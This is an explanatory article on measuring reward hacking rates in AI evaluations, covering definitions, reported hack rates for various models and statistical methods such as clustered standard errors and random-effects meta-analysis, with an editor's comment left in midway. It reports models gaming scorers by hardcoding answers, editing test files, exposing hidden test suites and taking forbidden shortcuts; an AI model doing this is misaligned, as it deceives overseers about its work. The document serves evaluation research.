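# Modeling Task-to-Task Variation in Reward Hacking Rates

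## Reward hacking and how its rate is measured

Reward hacking occurs when an AI model satisfies a task's scorer while violating the task's intent. The scorer grades each attempt and can be a set of automated tests, a checking script, or a second model with a grading rubric. AI developers, outside evaluators and government institutes count how often models do this and usually publish the result as a hack rate, often one percentage per model. That percentage averages over tasks that can range from ones the model hacks on every attempt to ones it never hacks.

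Suppose a programming task asks for a function that adds two numbers, but one of its tests wrongly requires 2 + 2 to return 5. A correct function fails that test, but a model can pass every test by adding a line that returns 5 when both inputs are 2. The function then gets a perfect score even though it adds 2 and 2 incorrectly. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) used this pattern in part of their evaluation in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They had a language model make the first test of existing programming problems subtly wrong, gave the evaluated model three attempts with feedback on each test, and counted a hack whenever a submission passed all the tests, including the wrong one.

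Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues call the behavior specification gaming and require that the action score highly and that developers or users did not intend it. Other evaluators say "cheating" and define it slightly differently. Hamin and Edelman, writing in late 2025 for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), distinguish grader gaming, such as commenting out the checks inside a test, from solution contamination, such as finding a walkthrough of the task on the internet. Both satisfy the scorer but defeat the purpose of the task, so both are reward hacking in the sense above. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts any shortcut that falls outside a task's scope or breaks its rules. AISI therefore counts failed attempts, which Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues would exclude because they earn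 no high score.

None of these definitions requires a motive. According to NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency), a violation of the evaluator's intent matters for a measurement's validity regardless of what the model understood or should have understood.

### Why "reward"

The term "reward hacking" comes from reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training in which a developer lets a model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model to make what it did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is the reward. In an evaluation, the evaluator sees the score but nobody uses it to adjust the model. A model that hacks an evaluation therefore receives no reward for it, and the term refers to behavior the model probably learned during training. For this reason, some researchers use "reward hacking" only for behavior in training.

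*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains how models learn to hack rewards. Training scores are proxies for the real aim. For example, passing the tests stands in for working code, and a good user rating for a helpful conversation. Where the proxy doesn't match the aim, a hack can score as well as honest work, and training then reinforces it in the same way.

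Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found some direct evidence for this by comparing four pairs of models, each pair a model before and after RL training for reasoning. The later model hacked more in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170% (100% is a doubling). The increase averaged 301% in their coding settings and 43% in the others, which is consistent with the heavy use of coding problems in RL training. Part of the rise may reflect greater competence, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to hack at all. The researchers also could not tell how much of the behavior in leading models came from specific exploits that had earned reward and how much from a general style of reasoning. The evidence therefore supports little more than saying that any particular hack was probably learned in training.

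### Models, tasks and runs

The data behind a hack rate form a grid, with models on one side and tasks on the other. A task is one problem together with its instructions, environment and scorer. Each cell holds one or more runs, and a run is one complete attempt by one model at one task. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so the same model may hack in one run of a task and work honestly in another.

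Evaluators fill this grid in very different ways. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used School of Reward Hacks, a collection of 1,073 tasks with exploitable grading, and ran each task once. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran one prompt 100 times for each result in a setting where the model plays a salesperson who can reach a quota only by logging invalid sales.

A judge, which may be a person, a program or a language model, then labels each run as hacked or not hacked. A program is enough for the corrupted programming problems, because any run that passes the wrong test is a hack. For most other tasks, a person or language model has to read the run. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, the judge is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reads the prompt and the final answer but not the reasoning. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) takes tasks from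 the same collection but uses GLM-5 as the judge, with a rubric that also covers the reasoning. Under that rubric, an answer that genuinely does the task is not a hack, even if it is mediocre or happens to satisfy the metric.

Many judges give each run a score, and someone has to choose the score at which a run counts as hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 is a straightforward attempt and 5 is a partial attempt with elements that appear designed to satisfy the evaluation. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a study of how reliably AI agents carry out repairs, uses a suspicion score between 0 and 1 with two cut-offs. A run at 0.3 or above counts as an attempt, which includes merely probing for solution files. A run at 0.85 or above counts as an exploit, and as a successful exploit if the agent also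 earned the award. The same runs therefore give three hack rates, and the attempt rate is always at least as high as the other two. Judges also make mistakes, which can bias the measured rate even when the number of runs is large.

Some designs do not fit the yes-or-no scheme. In another setting from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a customer service model must give every customer a link for rating the conversation, and the hack is to withhold the link more often from hostile customers than from friendly ones. The researchers cannot detect this from a single conversation, so they subtract the withholding rate for friendly customers from the rate for hostile customers and set negative results to zero. Because the result is a difference between two rates, methods for simple counts do not apply to it directly.

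### Who publishes hack rates, and why

Developers publish reward hacking rates mainly in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that took the hardest problems from a set of cybersecurity exercises and planted an easier, forbidden route to a flag in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden route in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in none. OpenAI notes that the test covers two planted services under unusually hard conditions and gives limited evidence about other tasks. *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of Anthropic's findings, reports that Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of the time on coding problems with no honest solution, compared with 45.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

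Outside evaluators need the rates partly because cheating can make their other measurements unreliable. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release and detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had run on the same agent software. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when every cheating run counted as a failure and more than 270 hours when those runs counted as successes. METR considered neither number robust and instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy.

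Government institutes also measure cheating. In July 2026, AISI used a language model to check its cybersecurity evaluations for cheating and found that every model had attempted it. The rate was 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model, so those rates would correspond to about 67 and 37 runs (own calculation). CAISI searched its own logs for evaluations that models had solved by cheating, because such results mislead anyone deciding whether to adopt a model. Hamin and Edelman report a share of at least 0.3% on one cybersecurity benchmark and at least 4.8% on another.

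These percentages have different denominators. AISI divides by all runs. A June 2026 audit by the software company Cursor, which Rogero cites, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known solution in 63% of its *successful* runs on a coding benchmark. A model that often fails can have hacked a large share of its successful runs but only a modest share of all its runs. From here on, a hack rate means hacked runs divided by all runs, for one model on one task, unless otherwise stated.

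### From counts to a rate

An invented data set makes the arithmetic concrete. One model attempts six tasks, 20 times each:

| Task (invented data) | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked runs out of 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 20 |
| Observed hack rate | 0% | 0% | 5% | 10% | 60% | 100% |

The model hacked task C in 1 of 20 runs, an observed rate of 5%. The goal is to learn the true rate, which is the share of runs the model would hack if it attempted the task an unlimited number of times, but 20 runs give only a rough estimate. The difference between the observed rate and the true rate is called sampling error.

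Suppose the true rate is 5% and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no hacks in 20 runs is then 0.95^20, or 36%. The chance of exactly one hack is 38%, and the chance of two or more is 26%. An evaluator who repeated the 20 runs would therefore report a rate other than 5% more often than not.

Conversely, a single hack in 20 runs is compatible with a wide range of true rates. A common way to express this range is a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a procedure that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which works well for small counts and never extends below zero. For 1 hack in 20 runs, it extends from 0.9% to 23.6% (own calculation). With 100 hacks in 2,000 runs of the same task, the observed rate would still be 5%, but the interval would shrink to between 4.1% and 6.0%. Precision improves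 with the square root of the number of runs, so a hundred times as many runs makes the interval about a tenth as wide, or slightly narrower here because the small-sample interval is so lopsided.

### Log-odds

Percentages are an awkward scale for comparing tasks whose rates lie near 0% or 100%. A rise from 5% to 10% doubles the number of hacks, while a rise from 50% to 55% is a small change in a model that already hacks half the time, yet both are five points. Most statistical models for rates therefore work with log-odds. The odds of a hack are *p*/(1 − *p*), the hack rate divided by the rate of honest runs, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

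| Hack rate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | +2.94 |

On this scale, the rise from 5% to 10% is a step of 0.75 and the rise from 50% to 55% is a step of 0.20. Log-odds also have no upper or lower limit. Any number converts back to a rate strictly between 0% and 100%, so a model that adds and subtracts on the log-odds scale cannot predict a rate of −3%. However, an observed rate of exactly 0% or 100%, as on tasks A, B and F, has no finite log-odds, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

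### Chance and real differences between tasks

The observed rates in the invented data range from 0% to 100%. Such a spread can come from chance in a limited number of runs, from real differences in how often the model hacks each task, or from both.

Chance alone can explain the differences among tasks A to D, which together contain 3 hacks in 80 runs. If all four tasks had the same true rate, 3 hacks spread at random over the 80 runs would produce the observed pattern (two on one task, one on another, none on the remaining two) 56% of the time, more often than any other pattern (own calculation). The data therefore give no reason to think that the model's true rate differs between tasks D and A, although one observed rate is 10% and the other 0%. The true rates on tasks C and E almost certainly do differ. If their 13 hacks were scattered at random over their 40 runs, a split at least as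 uneven as 1 against 12 would occur about once in 2,300 tries.

Evaluation statistics has an established way to make the same separation for accuracy scores. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, divides the variation in benchmark results into variation between questions and variation within them, which is a model's inconsistency when it is given the same question again. NIST's announcement of that work, *New Report*, gives the example of two sets of reasoning questions that look alike if only averages are compared, because a group of models averaged roughly 83% on both. Results on the set about simple tables were more consistent for each single question, but varied more from one question to the next, than results on the set about logical fallacies.

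Separating differences in hack rate between tasks from chance variation between runs requires several tasks with at least two runs on each. A hundred runs of a single sales prompt measure chance on that prompt but give no information about other tasks. One run on each of 1,073 tasks can't show how much results vary between runs of the same task. If 10% of those runs were hacks, the model might have a 10% chance of hacking every task, or it might always hack a tenth of the tasks and never the rest, and the 1,073 labels would look the same in either case.

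## What a single pooled rate averages over

In June 2025, METR reported how often o3, then one of OpenAI's leading models, hacked on two suites of tasks. On HCAST, a broad collection of software, cybersecurity and machine learning tasks, o3 hacked in 0.7% of its runs. On RE-Bench, a small set of open-ended problems in machine learning research, it hacked in about 30% of runs, more than 43 times as often. On one task it hacked in every run. The higher rate on RE-Bench may be partly because the suite lets the model check its score as it works.

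Newer models have replaced o3, but its results show how much a combined rate depends on the mix of tasks. If an evaluator had merged the two suites and RE-Bench had supplied 10% of the runs, the combined rate would have been 0.9 × 0.7% + 0.1 × 30.1%, or 3.6%. If RE-Bench had supplied half the runs, the combined rate would have been 15.4%, even with no change in the model's behavior (own calculation, taking the RE-Bench rate as exactly 43 times the other suite's).

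METR's work on 2026 models suggests a similar concentration. In one analysis of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR discarded the cheating runs, which left several of the long tasks with no data. This implies that the model cheated in every run METR had for those tasks. The time horizon estimated from the remaining runs was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite, and in another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR gave no percentage for the model's cheating, and it believes that prompts and the exact wording of task instructions can affect the rate.

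Results from a benchmark still in development are even more lopsided. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 0% of the time in almost every environment and substantially in only two, for an average of roughly 10%. If the benchmark had ten equally weighted environments, those two would have to average about 50% (own calculation). peralice calls the findings very tentative, but whenever a model hacks a few tasks often and the rest hardly ever, few or no tasks have rates near the average.

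The invented data from the previous section have the same shape. In 20 runs on each of tasks A to F, the model hacked 0, 0, 1, 2, 12 and 20 times, which makes 35 hacks in 120 runs and a pooled rate of 29.2%. Task D's rate is the closest to this, at 10%, so the pooled rate is off by at least 19 percentage points for every task.

### Weighting by runs and weighting by tasks

There are two common ways to compute a pooled rate. The run-weighted average divides all hacked runs by all runs, so a task with more runs counts for more. The task-weighted average takes the hack rate of each task and then averages those rates, so every task counts equally. If *x* is the number of hacked runs on a task and *n* the number of runs, the formulas are:

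- run-weighted: (sum of *x*) / (sum of *n*)
- task-weighted: (sum of *x*/*n*) / (number of tasks)

With 20 runs on every task, the run-weighted and task-weighted averages are both 29.2%. If the evaluator had run task F 100 times and the model had hacked every run, the run-weighted average would rise to 115/200, or 57.5%, while the task-weighted average would stay at 29.2%. If the evaluator had instead spent the extra 80 runs on task A and seen no hacks in them, the run-weighted average would fall to 17.5%.

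The gap between the two averages equals the covariance between a task's number of runs and its hack rate, which measures whether the two rise and fall together, divided by the average number of runs per task. Unequal run counts don't create a gap if they are uncorrelated with hack rates. A correlation can arise when short tasks are both quick to repeat and easy to exploit, or when an evaluator adds runs to a task because the first few looked suspicious. Discarding runs can also create one when it removes the most data from the tasks with the most cheating.

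The choice between the two averages depends on what determined the run counts. A run-weighted average is suitable when each kind of task was run in proportion to how often it comes up in practice, but this is rare. In most evaluations, run counts depend on budgets and crashes, so the task-weighted average is easier to interpret. Reweighting the results to match real use is a separate step.

### The standard error of a pooled rate

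A published rate should come with a measure of its precision, usually the standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates. Under the normal approximation, a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate.

For a share *p* of *n* independent runs, the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. With *p* = 0.292 and *n* = 120, that gives 4.1 percentage points and a 95% interval from 21% to 37%. But the 120 runs are not independent draws from the set of possible tasks, since anyone who has seen the result of one run of task F can guess the results of the other 19.

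In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a larger, unseen population of questions. The aim is to estimate the average over that population, and a different sample of questions would have given a different result. When an evaluator asks each question several times, Miller warns against computing a standard error from all the answers together, because answers to the same question are not independent. He recommends averaging the answers to each question and computing the standard error from those averages.

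The six rates in the invented data are 0%, 0%, 5%, 10%, 60% and 100%, with a standard deviation of 41.5 percentage points. Dividing by the square root of six gives a standard error of 17.0 points, about four times the figure for independent runs (own calculation).

Miller also gives a formula for clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences for observations that come in groups. For every pair of observations in the same group, the formula multiplies their differences from the overall average and adds the product to a sum, which increases or decreases the ordinary squared standard error. In the invented data, every run of task F is 0.71 above the average of 0.29, so each pair of runs on that task adds 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.50, to the sum. Each pair on task A adds 0.29 × 0.29, or 0.085. If runs of the same task were no more alike than runs of different tasks, positive and negative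 products would roughly cancel, and the clustered standard error would be about the same as the ordinary one.

For the 120 runs, this formula gives a standard error of 15.5 points instead of 17.0, because it divides by the number of tasks, while the calculation from task averages divides by one less. The difference would be negligible with hundreds of tasks, but with six it shows that the standard error is itself a rough estimate. The 95% interval, 29.2% plus or minus 1.96 × 17.0 points, runs from −4% to 62%, even though a hack rate can't be negative. The approximation behind the interval needs many more than six tasks.

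Clustering also matters in real evaluations. Using results from Anthropic models, Miller compared the two kinds of standard error on three benchmarks whose questions come in related groups:

| Benchmark | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

DROP and RACE-H include several questions about each passage, and MGSM includes each mathematics question in many languages. The ratios come from accuracy scores, so they don't show how large the correction is for reward hacking. *evalci* (2026), a Python library that implements Miller's methods, cites the threefold ratio in connection with repeated sampling of the same item, but Miller measured it on different questions about shared passages. Repeated runs of one task can be more alike than answers to different questions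 about one passage, as they are for tasks A, B and F in the invented data.

### The design effect

The design effect measures how much clustering increases the variance of an estimate. It is the squared standard error that accounts for the grouping, divided by the squared standard error that ignores it. For the invented data, it is (17.0/4.15)², or about 17.

To see where such a large number comes from, suppose an evaluator draws *k* tasks at random and runs each one *m* times. Let *V* be the variance of the true hack rate *p* across tasks, and let *W* be the average across tasks of *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a single run within a task. The variance of one run on a randomly chosen task is then *V* + *W*.

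If all *km* runs were independent, the squared standard error of the pooled rate would be (*V* + *W*)/(*km*). In fact only the within-task part shrinks with every run. The evaluator has drawn just *k* tasks, so the between-task part shrinks only with *k*, and the squared standard error is *V*/*k* + *W*/(*km*). Dividing the second expression by the first gives

design effect = (*mV* + *W*)/(*V* + *W*) = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* = *V*/(*V* + *W*).

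The quantity *ρ* is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike two runs of the same task are. If every task had the same true rate, *ρ* would be 0, the design effect would be 1, and treating the runs as independent would be correct. If the model hacked each task either always or never, *ρ* would be 1 and the design effect would equal *m*, because 19 of the 20 runs on each task would be redundant. A design effect of 16.7 with 20 runs per task corresponds to a *ρ* of about 0.83, although six tasks are too few to estimate it precisely.

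The effective sample size is the number of runs divided by the design effect, here 120/16.7, or about 7. The 120 runs therefore estimate the average over the wider population of tasks about as precisely as one run on each of seven different tasks would.

More runs on the same tasks do little to reduce the standard error once *V* dominates. Miller works through a case in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds. In the invented data, unlimited runs on the same six tasks would reduce the standard error only from 17.0 to about 16.8 points (own calculation).

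Miller advises against trying to remove the noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each word. In a true-or-false evaluation with the same even spread of chances, a model at temperature zero always gives its likelier answer, so every chance becomes 0 or 1 and the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. Noise within questions becomes variance between them, which repetition can't reduce. A hack rate could change in a similar way. On task E, where the model hacked 12 of 20 runs, it might hack every run at temperature zero, and the evaluator would then be measuring a different behavior.

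All of this assumes that the tasks are a random sample, which they rarely are in reward hacking evaluations. Evaluators often write tasks specifically to offer a tempting shortcut. A standard error of 17.0 points then describes uncertainty about the hacking rate on other tasks written the same way, not about the rate in ordinary use.

### Fixed suites and regression checks

Some evaluators care only about the tasks in their suite. For example, a developer may run the same suite on every new version of a model to see whether hacking has become more common. For this purpose, the six tasks are the whole population, and repeating the evaluation would produce new runs of the same tasks.

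The between-task variance then drops out, and the standard error comes from the variation within tasks alone. For the invented data it is 2.3 points. The same 29.2% therefore has three possible standard errors (own calculations):

| What the calculation assumes | Standard error |
|---|---|
| The same six tasks, with new runs | 2.3 points |
| 120 independent runs | 4.1 points |
| Six tasks sampled from many | 17.0 points |

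The middle figure is the easiest to compute, but it is too large for a fixed suite, because it counts differences between tasks as noise although the tasks never change. It is also far too small for a claim about new tasks. The figure of 2.3 points is probably somewhat low, since tasks A, B and F contribute no variation and it is hard to be sure after 20 runs that their true rates are exactly 0% or 100%.

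The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI safety company Gray Swan, is a public example of a fixed suite. Gray Swan keeps the test items private and runs new models on them as they come out. The reward hacking score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, so it is a task-weighted rate that treats each scenario as a task. In late 2026 the scores included 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Because every model is tested on the same suite, differences in task mix cannot explain these gaps.

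The scores don't show how hacking rates vary across scenarios. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could come from one scenario with a rate of 20% and 24 with no hacks, or from a rate of 0.8% on all of them. An average of 18.6% could mean that the model nearly always hacks five scenarios and never hacks the other twenty (own calculations). A developer trying to fix the behavior would respond very differently to hacking concentrated in a few scenarios than to hacking spread evenly across all of them.

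Some scenarios also share an environment. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 25 scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Scenarios in the same environment may share a weakness in it. If so, the number of independent units for a claim about new environments is closer to 11 than to 25, and much smaller than the number of runs.

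Even in a regression check, behavior can change while the pooled rate stays the same. Suppose a new version of the invented model hacks task F in 8 runs instead of 20 and task A in 12 runs instead of none. The pooled rate is still 29.2% (35 hacks in 120 runs), but the new version now hacks a task that the old one always completed honestly.

<!-- Note to the editor: the research tool marked METR's own-site copy of its June 2025 post "not to be used". The Substack page (S6) is the same post, so I left it out. The o3 figures above are the ones in your brief, without a source marker, and there are no task-by-task counts. -->

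## Random-effects meta-analysis of task rates

Meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies, most often medical trials of the same treatment. An evaluation with several runs per task has a similar structure, because each task, like each trial, gives an estimate with its own sampling error, and the true values also differ. Random-effects meta-analysis estimates both the average of the true values and how much they vary.

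*A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) shows that two data sets can have the same mean effect and standard error even when their results vary by very different amounts. The first contains eight real trials of the blood protein albumin in critically ill patients, with no sign of variation beyond chance. The second contains 80 invented studies whose effects vary widely in size and direction. The standard errors match because the larger number of studies in the second set offsets the greater variation. The mean describes every trial in the first set fairly well, but it is a poor description of many studies in the second.

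Researchers have applied random-effects meta-analysis to AI agents, though not to hack rates. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) treated each of 126 coding-agent configurations as a separate study and examined which behaviors were associated with solving a task. Making fewer errors was associated with more success in 47 configurations and less success in 48. An evaluator could analyze hack rates the same way by treating each task as a study.

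### The statistical model

For task *i*, the model is

*yᵢ* = *μ* + *uᵢ* + *eᵢ*

Here *yᵢ* is the observed log-odds of a hack on task *i*, and *μ* is the true log-odds on a typical task. *uᵢ* is the difference between task *i*'s true log-odds and *μ*, and *eᵢ* is the sampling error from the limited number of runs. Adding runs shrinks the variance of *eᵢ*, written *vᵢ*, but does not change the variance of *uᵢ*, written *τ*² (tau-squared).

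The between-task standard deviation, *τ*, is the square root of *τ*². If *τ* is 0, every task has the same true hack rate and the observed differences are due to chance. If *τ* is 1, the odds of a hack on a task one standard deviation above the typical task are 2.7 times the typical odds. If *τ* is 2, they are 7.4 times the typical odds.

Analysts usually assume that the *uᵢ* follow a normal distribution. They also need the tasks to be exchangeable, meaning that before seeing results they have no reason to expect a higher rate on one task than on another. According to Higgins and colleagues, exchangeability is a judgment of similarity and does not require random sampling of studies from a larger collection. That helps with reward hacking evaluations, whose tasks are rarely a random sample. But exchangeability fails if the evaluator knows, for example, that half of the tasks let the AI model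 see its score. The analysis should then include that feature, as in meta-regression.

### Estimating the variation between tasks

With *x* hacks in *n* runs, the observed log-odds are ln(*x*/(*n* − *x*)), and their sampling variance is approximately 1/*x* + 1/(*n* − *x*). Neither exists at 0% or 100%, as on tasks A, B and F of the invented data. The usual repair is a continuity correction, which adds 0.5 to both the hacked and the honest runs. Applying it to all six tasks gives these values (own calculation):

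| Task (invented data) | A and B, each | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked runs out of 20 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 20 |
| Corrected log-odds | −3.71 | −2.56 | −2.00 | 0.39 | 3.71 |
| Sampling variance | 2.05 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.05 |
| Weight if *τ* = 0 | 4.8% | 13.8% | 21.8% | 50.0% | 4.8% |
| Random-effects weight | 14.2% | 18.1% | 19.1% | 20.3% | 14.2% |

The first set of weights is proportional to *wᵢ* = 1/*vᵢ*, so the most precise estimates count the most. These weights would be best if all tasks had the same true rate. Task E alone receives half the weight, because log-odds are easiest to estimate when the rate is near 50%.

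The next step is Cochran's *Q*, which measures how far the tasks lie from their weighted mean *ȳ*:

*Q* = sum of *wᵢ*(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*)²

If chance were the only source of variation, *Q* would average *k* − 1, where *k* is the number of tasks. For the invented data, *k* − 1 is 5 and *Q* is 32.9. Under the normal approximation, chance alone would produce a value this large about four times in a million (own calculation). Higgins and colleagues nevertheless recommend estimating the size of the variation rather than testing whether it exists, since studies almost always differ somewhat.

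The best-known estimate of *τ*² comes from DerSimonian and Laird. As *Power analysis for random-effects meta-analysis* sets out, the expected value of *Q* is (*k* − 1) + *Cτ*². The constant *C* is *S*₁ − *S*₂/*S*₁, where *S*₁ is the sum of the weights and *S*₂ is the sum of their squares. Putting the observed *Q* in place of its expected value and solving for *τ*² gives

*τ*² = (*Q* − (*k* − 1))/*C*, or 0 if the result is negative.

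For the invented data *C* is 6.85, so *τ*² is 27.85/6.85, or 4.07, and *τ* is 2.02 (own calculation).

The final weights are proportional to 1/(*vᵢ* + *τ*²). Because *τ*² is larger than any of the sampling variances, the weights are nearly equal. The weighted mean is *μ* = −1.29, and its standard error, one divided by the square root of the summed weights, is 0.93. On the percentage scale, the typical task has a hack rate of 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 63% (own calculation). This interval cannot extend below zero, unlike the one in the previous section, but it treats *τ*² as known. Higgins and colleagues allow for the uncertainty in *τ*² by replacing 1.96 with a value from the *t* distribution with *k* − 2 degrees of freedom, which widens the interval to between 2% and 78%.

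The main alternative to the DerSimonian–Laird estimate is restricted maximum likelihood, or REML. It chooses the *τ*² that makes the observed differences most probable, allowing for the mean also being an estimate. No formula gives this value, so a computer finds it by iteration. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, found that the two estimates led to almost identical prediction intervals in their simulations. The estimates differ more in the invented data, where REML gives a *τ*² of 5.9 instead of 4.1, although the typical rate hardly changes (own calculation). The DerSimonian–Laird method calls for caution partly because it treats the estimated sampling variances as exact. *Estimation of heterogeneity variance based on a generalized Q statistic in meta-analysis* calls this step convenient but unjustified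 and traces the method's known shortcomings to it.

With six tasks, both estimates are very rough. A 95% confidence interval for *τ* runs from 1.2 to 7.0 (own calculation). It comes from recalculating *Q* for many values of *τ*² and keeping those compatible with the data.

### A published tau for reward hacking

Estimates of *τ* for real hack rates are rare, but *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) provides one. Gomez gave eight AI models nine programming problems with faulty checkers, most of which rejected some correct answers. Each model attempted each problem five times in each condition. A run counted as a hack if the model hardcoded an answer or edited the test files. Without intervention, the hack rate on individual problems ranged from 2.5% to 77.5%.

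Gomez estimates the between-problem standard deviation at 1.07 on the log-odds scale, about half the value in the invented data. If the typical problem had a hack rate of 20%, then 95% of problems would have rates between about 3% and 67% (own calculation, treating 1.07 as exact). The standard deviation between AI models was similar, at 1.13.

Both figures probably understate the variation in a broader evaluation. Gomez chose problems already known to be faulty and kept only AI models that hacked at least 8% of the time in screening. Nine problems are also too few for a precise estimate, as Gomez acknowledges.

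For comparison, *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of sycophancy, reports a between-item standard deviation of 1.66 for models giving in to pressure in their reasoning. In Gomez's data, the standard deviation for *solving* the problems was 2.36. The problems therefore differed much more in difficulty than in how often the models hacked them.

### The typical task and the average rate

The meta-analysis gives 21.5% for the invented data, while the pooled rate from the previous section was 29.2%. Neither figure is wrong. On the log-odds scale, *μ* is both the mean and the median of the true values. Converting to percentages keeps the tasks in the same order, so 21.5% is still the median, and we expect half of all tasks of this kind to have a higher rate. The mean is higher than 21.5%, because the conversion compresses differences below the median more than equal differences above it.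 A task two units of log-odds above the typical one has a hack rate of 67%, which is 45 percentage points above the typical rate, while a task two units below has a rate of 4%, which is only 18 points below.

The mean hack rate over the fitted distribution (*μ* = −1.29, *τ* = 2.02) is 31% (own calculation), close to the pooled 29.2%. The difference comes from the continuity correction and the assumption of a normal distribution.

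To estimate how many hacks to expect across many tasks, a developer needs the average rate, because a few tasks with very high rates can produce most of the hacks. The typical rate is more useful for predicting behavior on an ordinary task. The two rates can differ greatly when *τ* is large, so a report should state which one it gives.

### I-squared

I-squared (*I*²) is the share of the observed variation between tasks that chance in the runs does not explain:

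*I*² = (*Q* − (*k* − 1))/*Q*, or 0 if the result is negative.

For the invented data it is 27.9/32.9, or 85% (own calculation). This does not mean that hack rates vary by 85%, or that they vary a lot. *I*² is a proportion, approximately *τ*²/(*τ*² + *v*), where *v* is the sampling variance of a typical task. Running each task more often reduces *v*, so *I*² rises even though the tasks are no more different than before:

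| Runs per task | Approximate *I*² when *τ* = 2.02 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 58% |
| 20 | 85% |
| 200 | 98% |

(Own calculation, assuming that the sampling variance falls in proportion to the number of runs.)

Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008) showed the same effect in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead* by artificially enlarging the trials in a real meta-analysis. As the trials grew, the estimates of *τ*² stayed the same on average while *I*² rose to nearly 100%.

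One evaluation can therefore have a higher *I*² than another but less variation between tasks. Gomez had a total of 40 baseline runs per problem across all eight AI models. With a *τ* of 1.07 and hack rates around 20%, *I*² would be about 88% (own calculation, ignoring differences between the AI models). That is slightly higher than in the invented data, where *τ* is almost twice as large.

For the same reason, fixed thresholds for *I*² are hard to defend. Ma and colleagues call an effect universal when *I*² is below 25% and configuration-specific when it is 75% or more. Under this rule, increasing the runs per task from 5 to 20 would move the tasks in the table from the middle category to the top one. *From Five-Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity*, a 2026 review, states that such cut-offs have no theoretical justification.

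The intraclass correlation from the previous section avoids the problem because it compares the variation between tasks with the variance of a single run, so it is the same whether the evaluator runs each task 5 times or 200.

### The prediction interval

The confidence interval for *μ* describes how well the evaluator knows the typical rate, and with enough tasks it becomes very narrow. It doesn't describe how much individual tasks differ from the typical one. For that, Higgins and colleagues proposed a prediction interval, which gives a range for the true value in a new study similar to the existing ones:

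*μ* ± *t* × √(*τ*² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of *μ*, and *t* comes from the *t* distribution with *k* − 2 degrees of freedom. With hundreds of tasks, SE shrinks toward zero but *τ* does not, so the interval never becomes narrower than the real spread of the tasks.

For the invented data, *t* is 2.78 and the square root is 2.22. The interval runs from −7.46 to 4.87 on the log-odds scale, or from about 0.1% to 99% as hack rates (own calculation). After 120 runs on six tasks, the evaluator can therefore say almost nothing about the hack rate on a seventh, and the pooled rate of 29.2% does not reflect this uncertainty.

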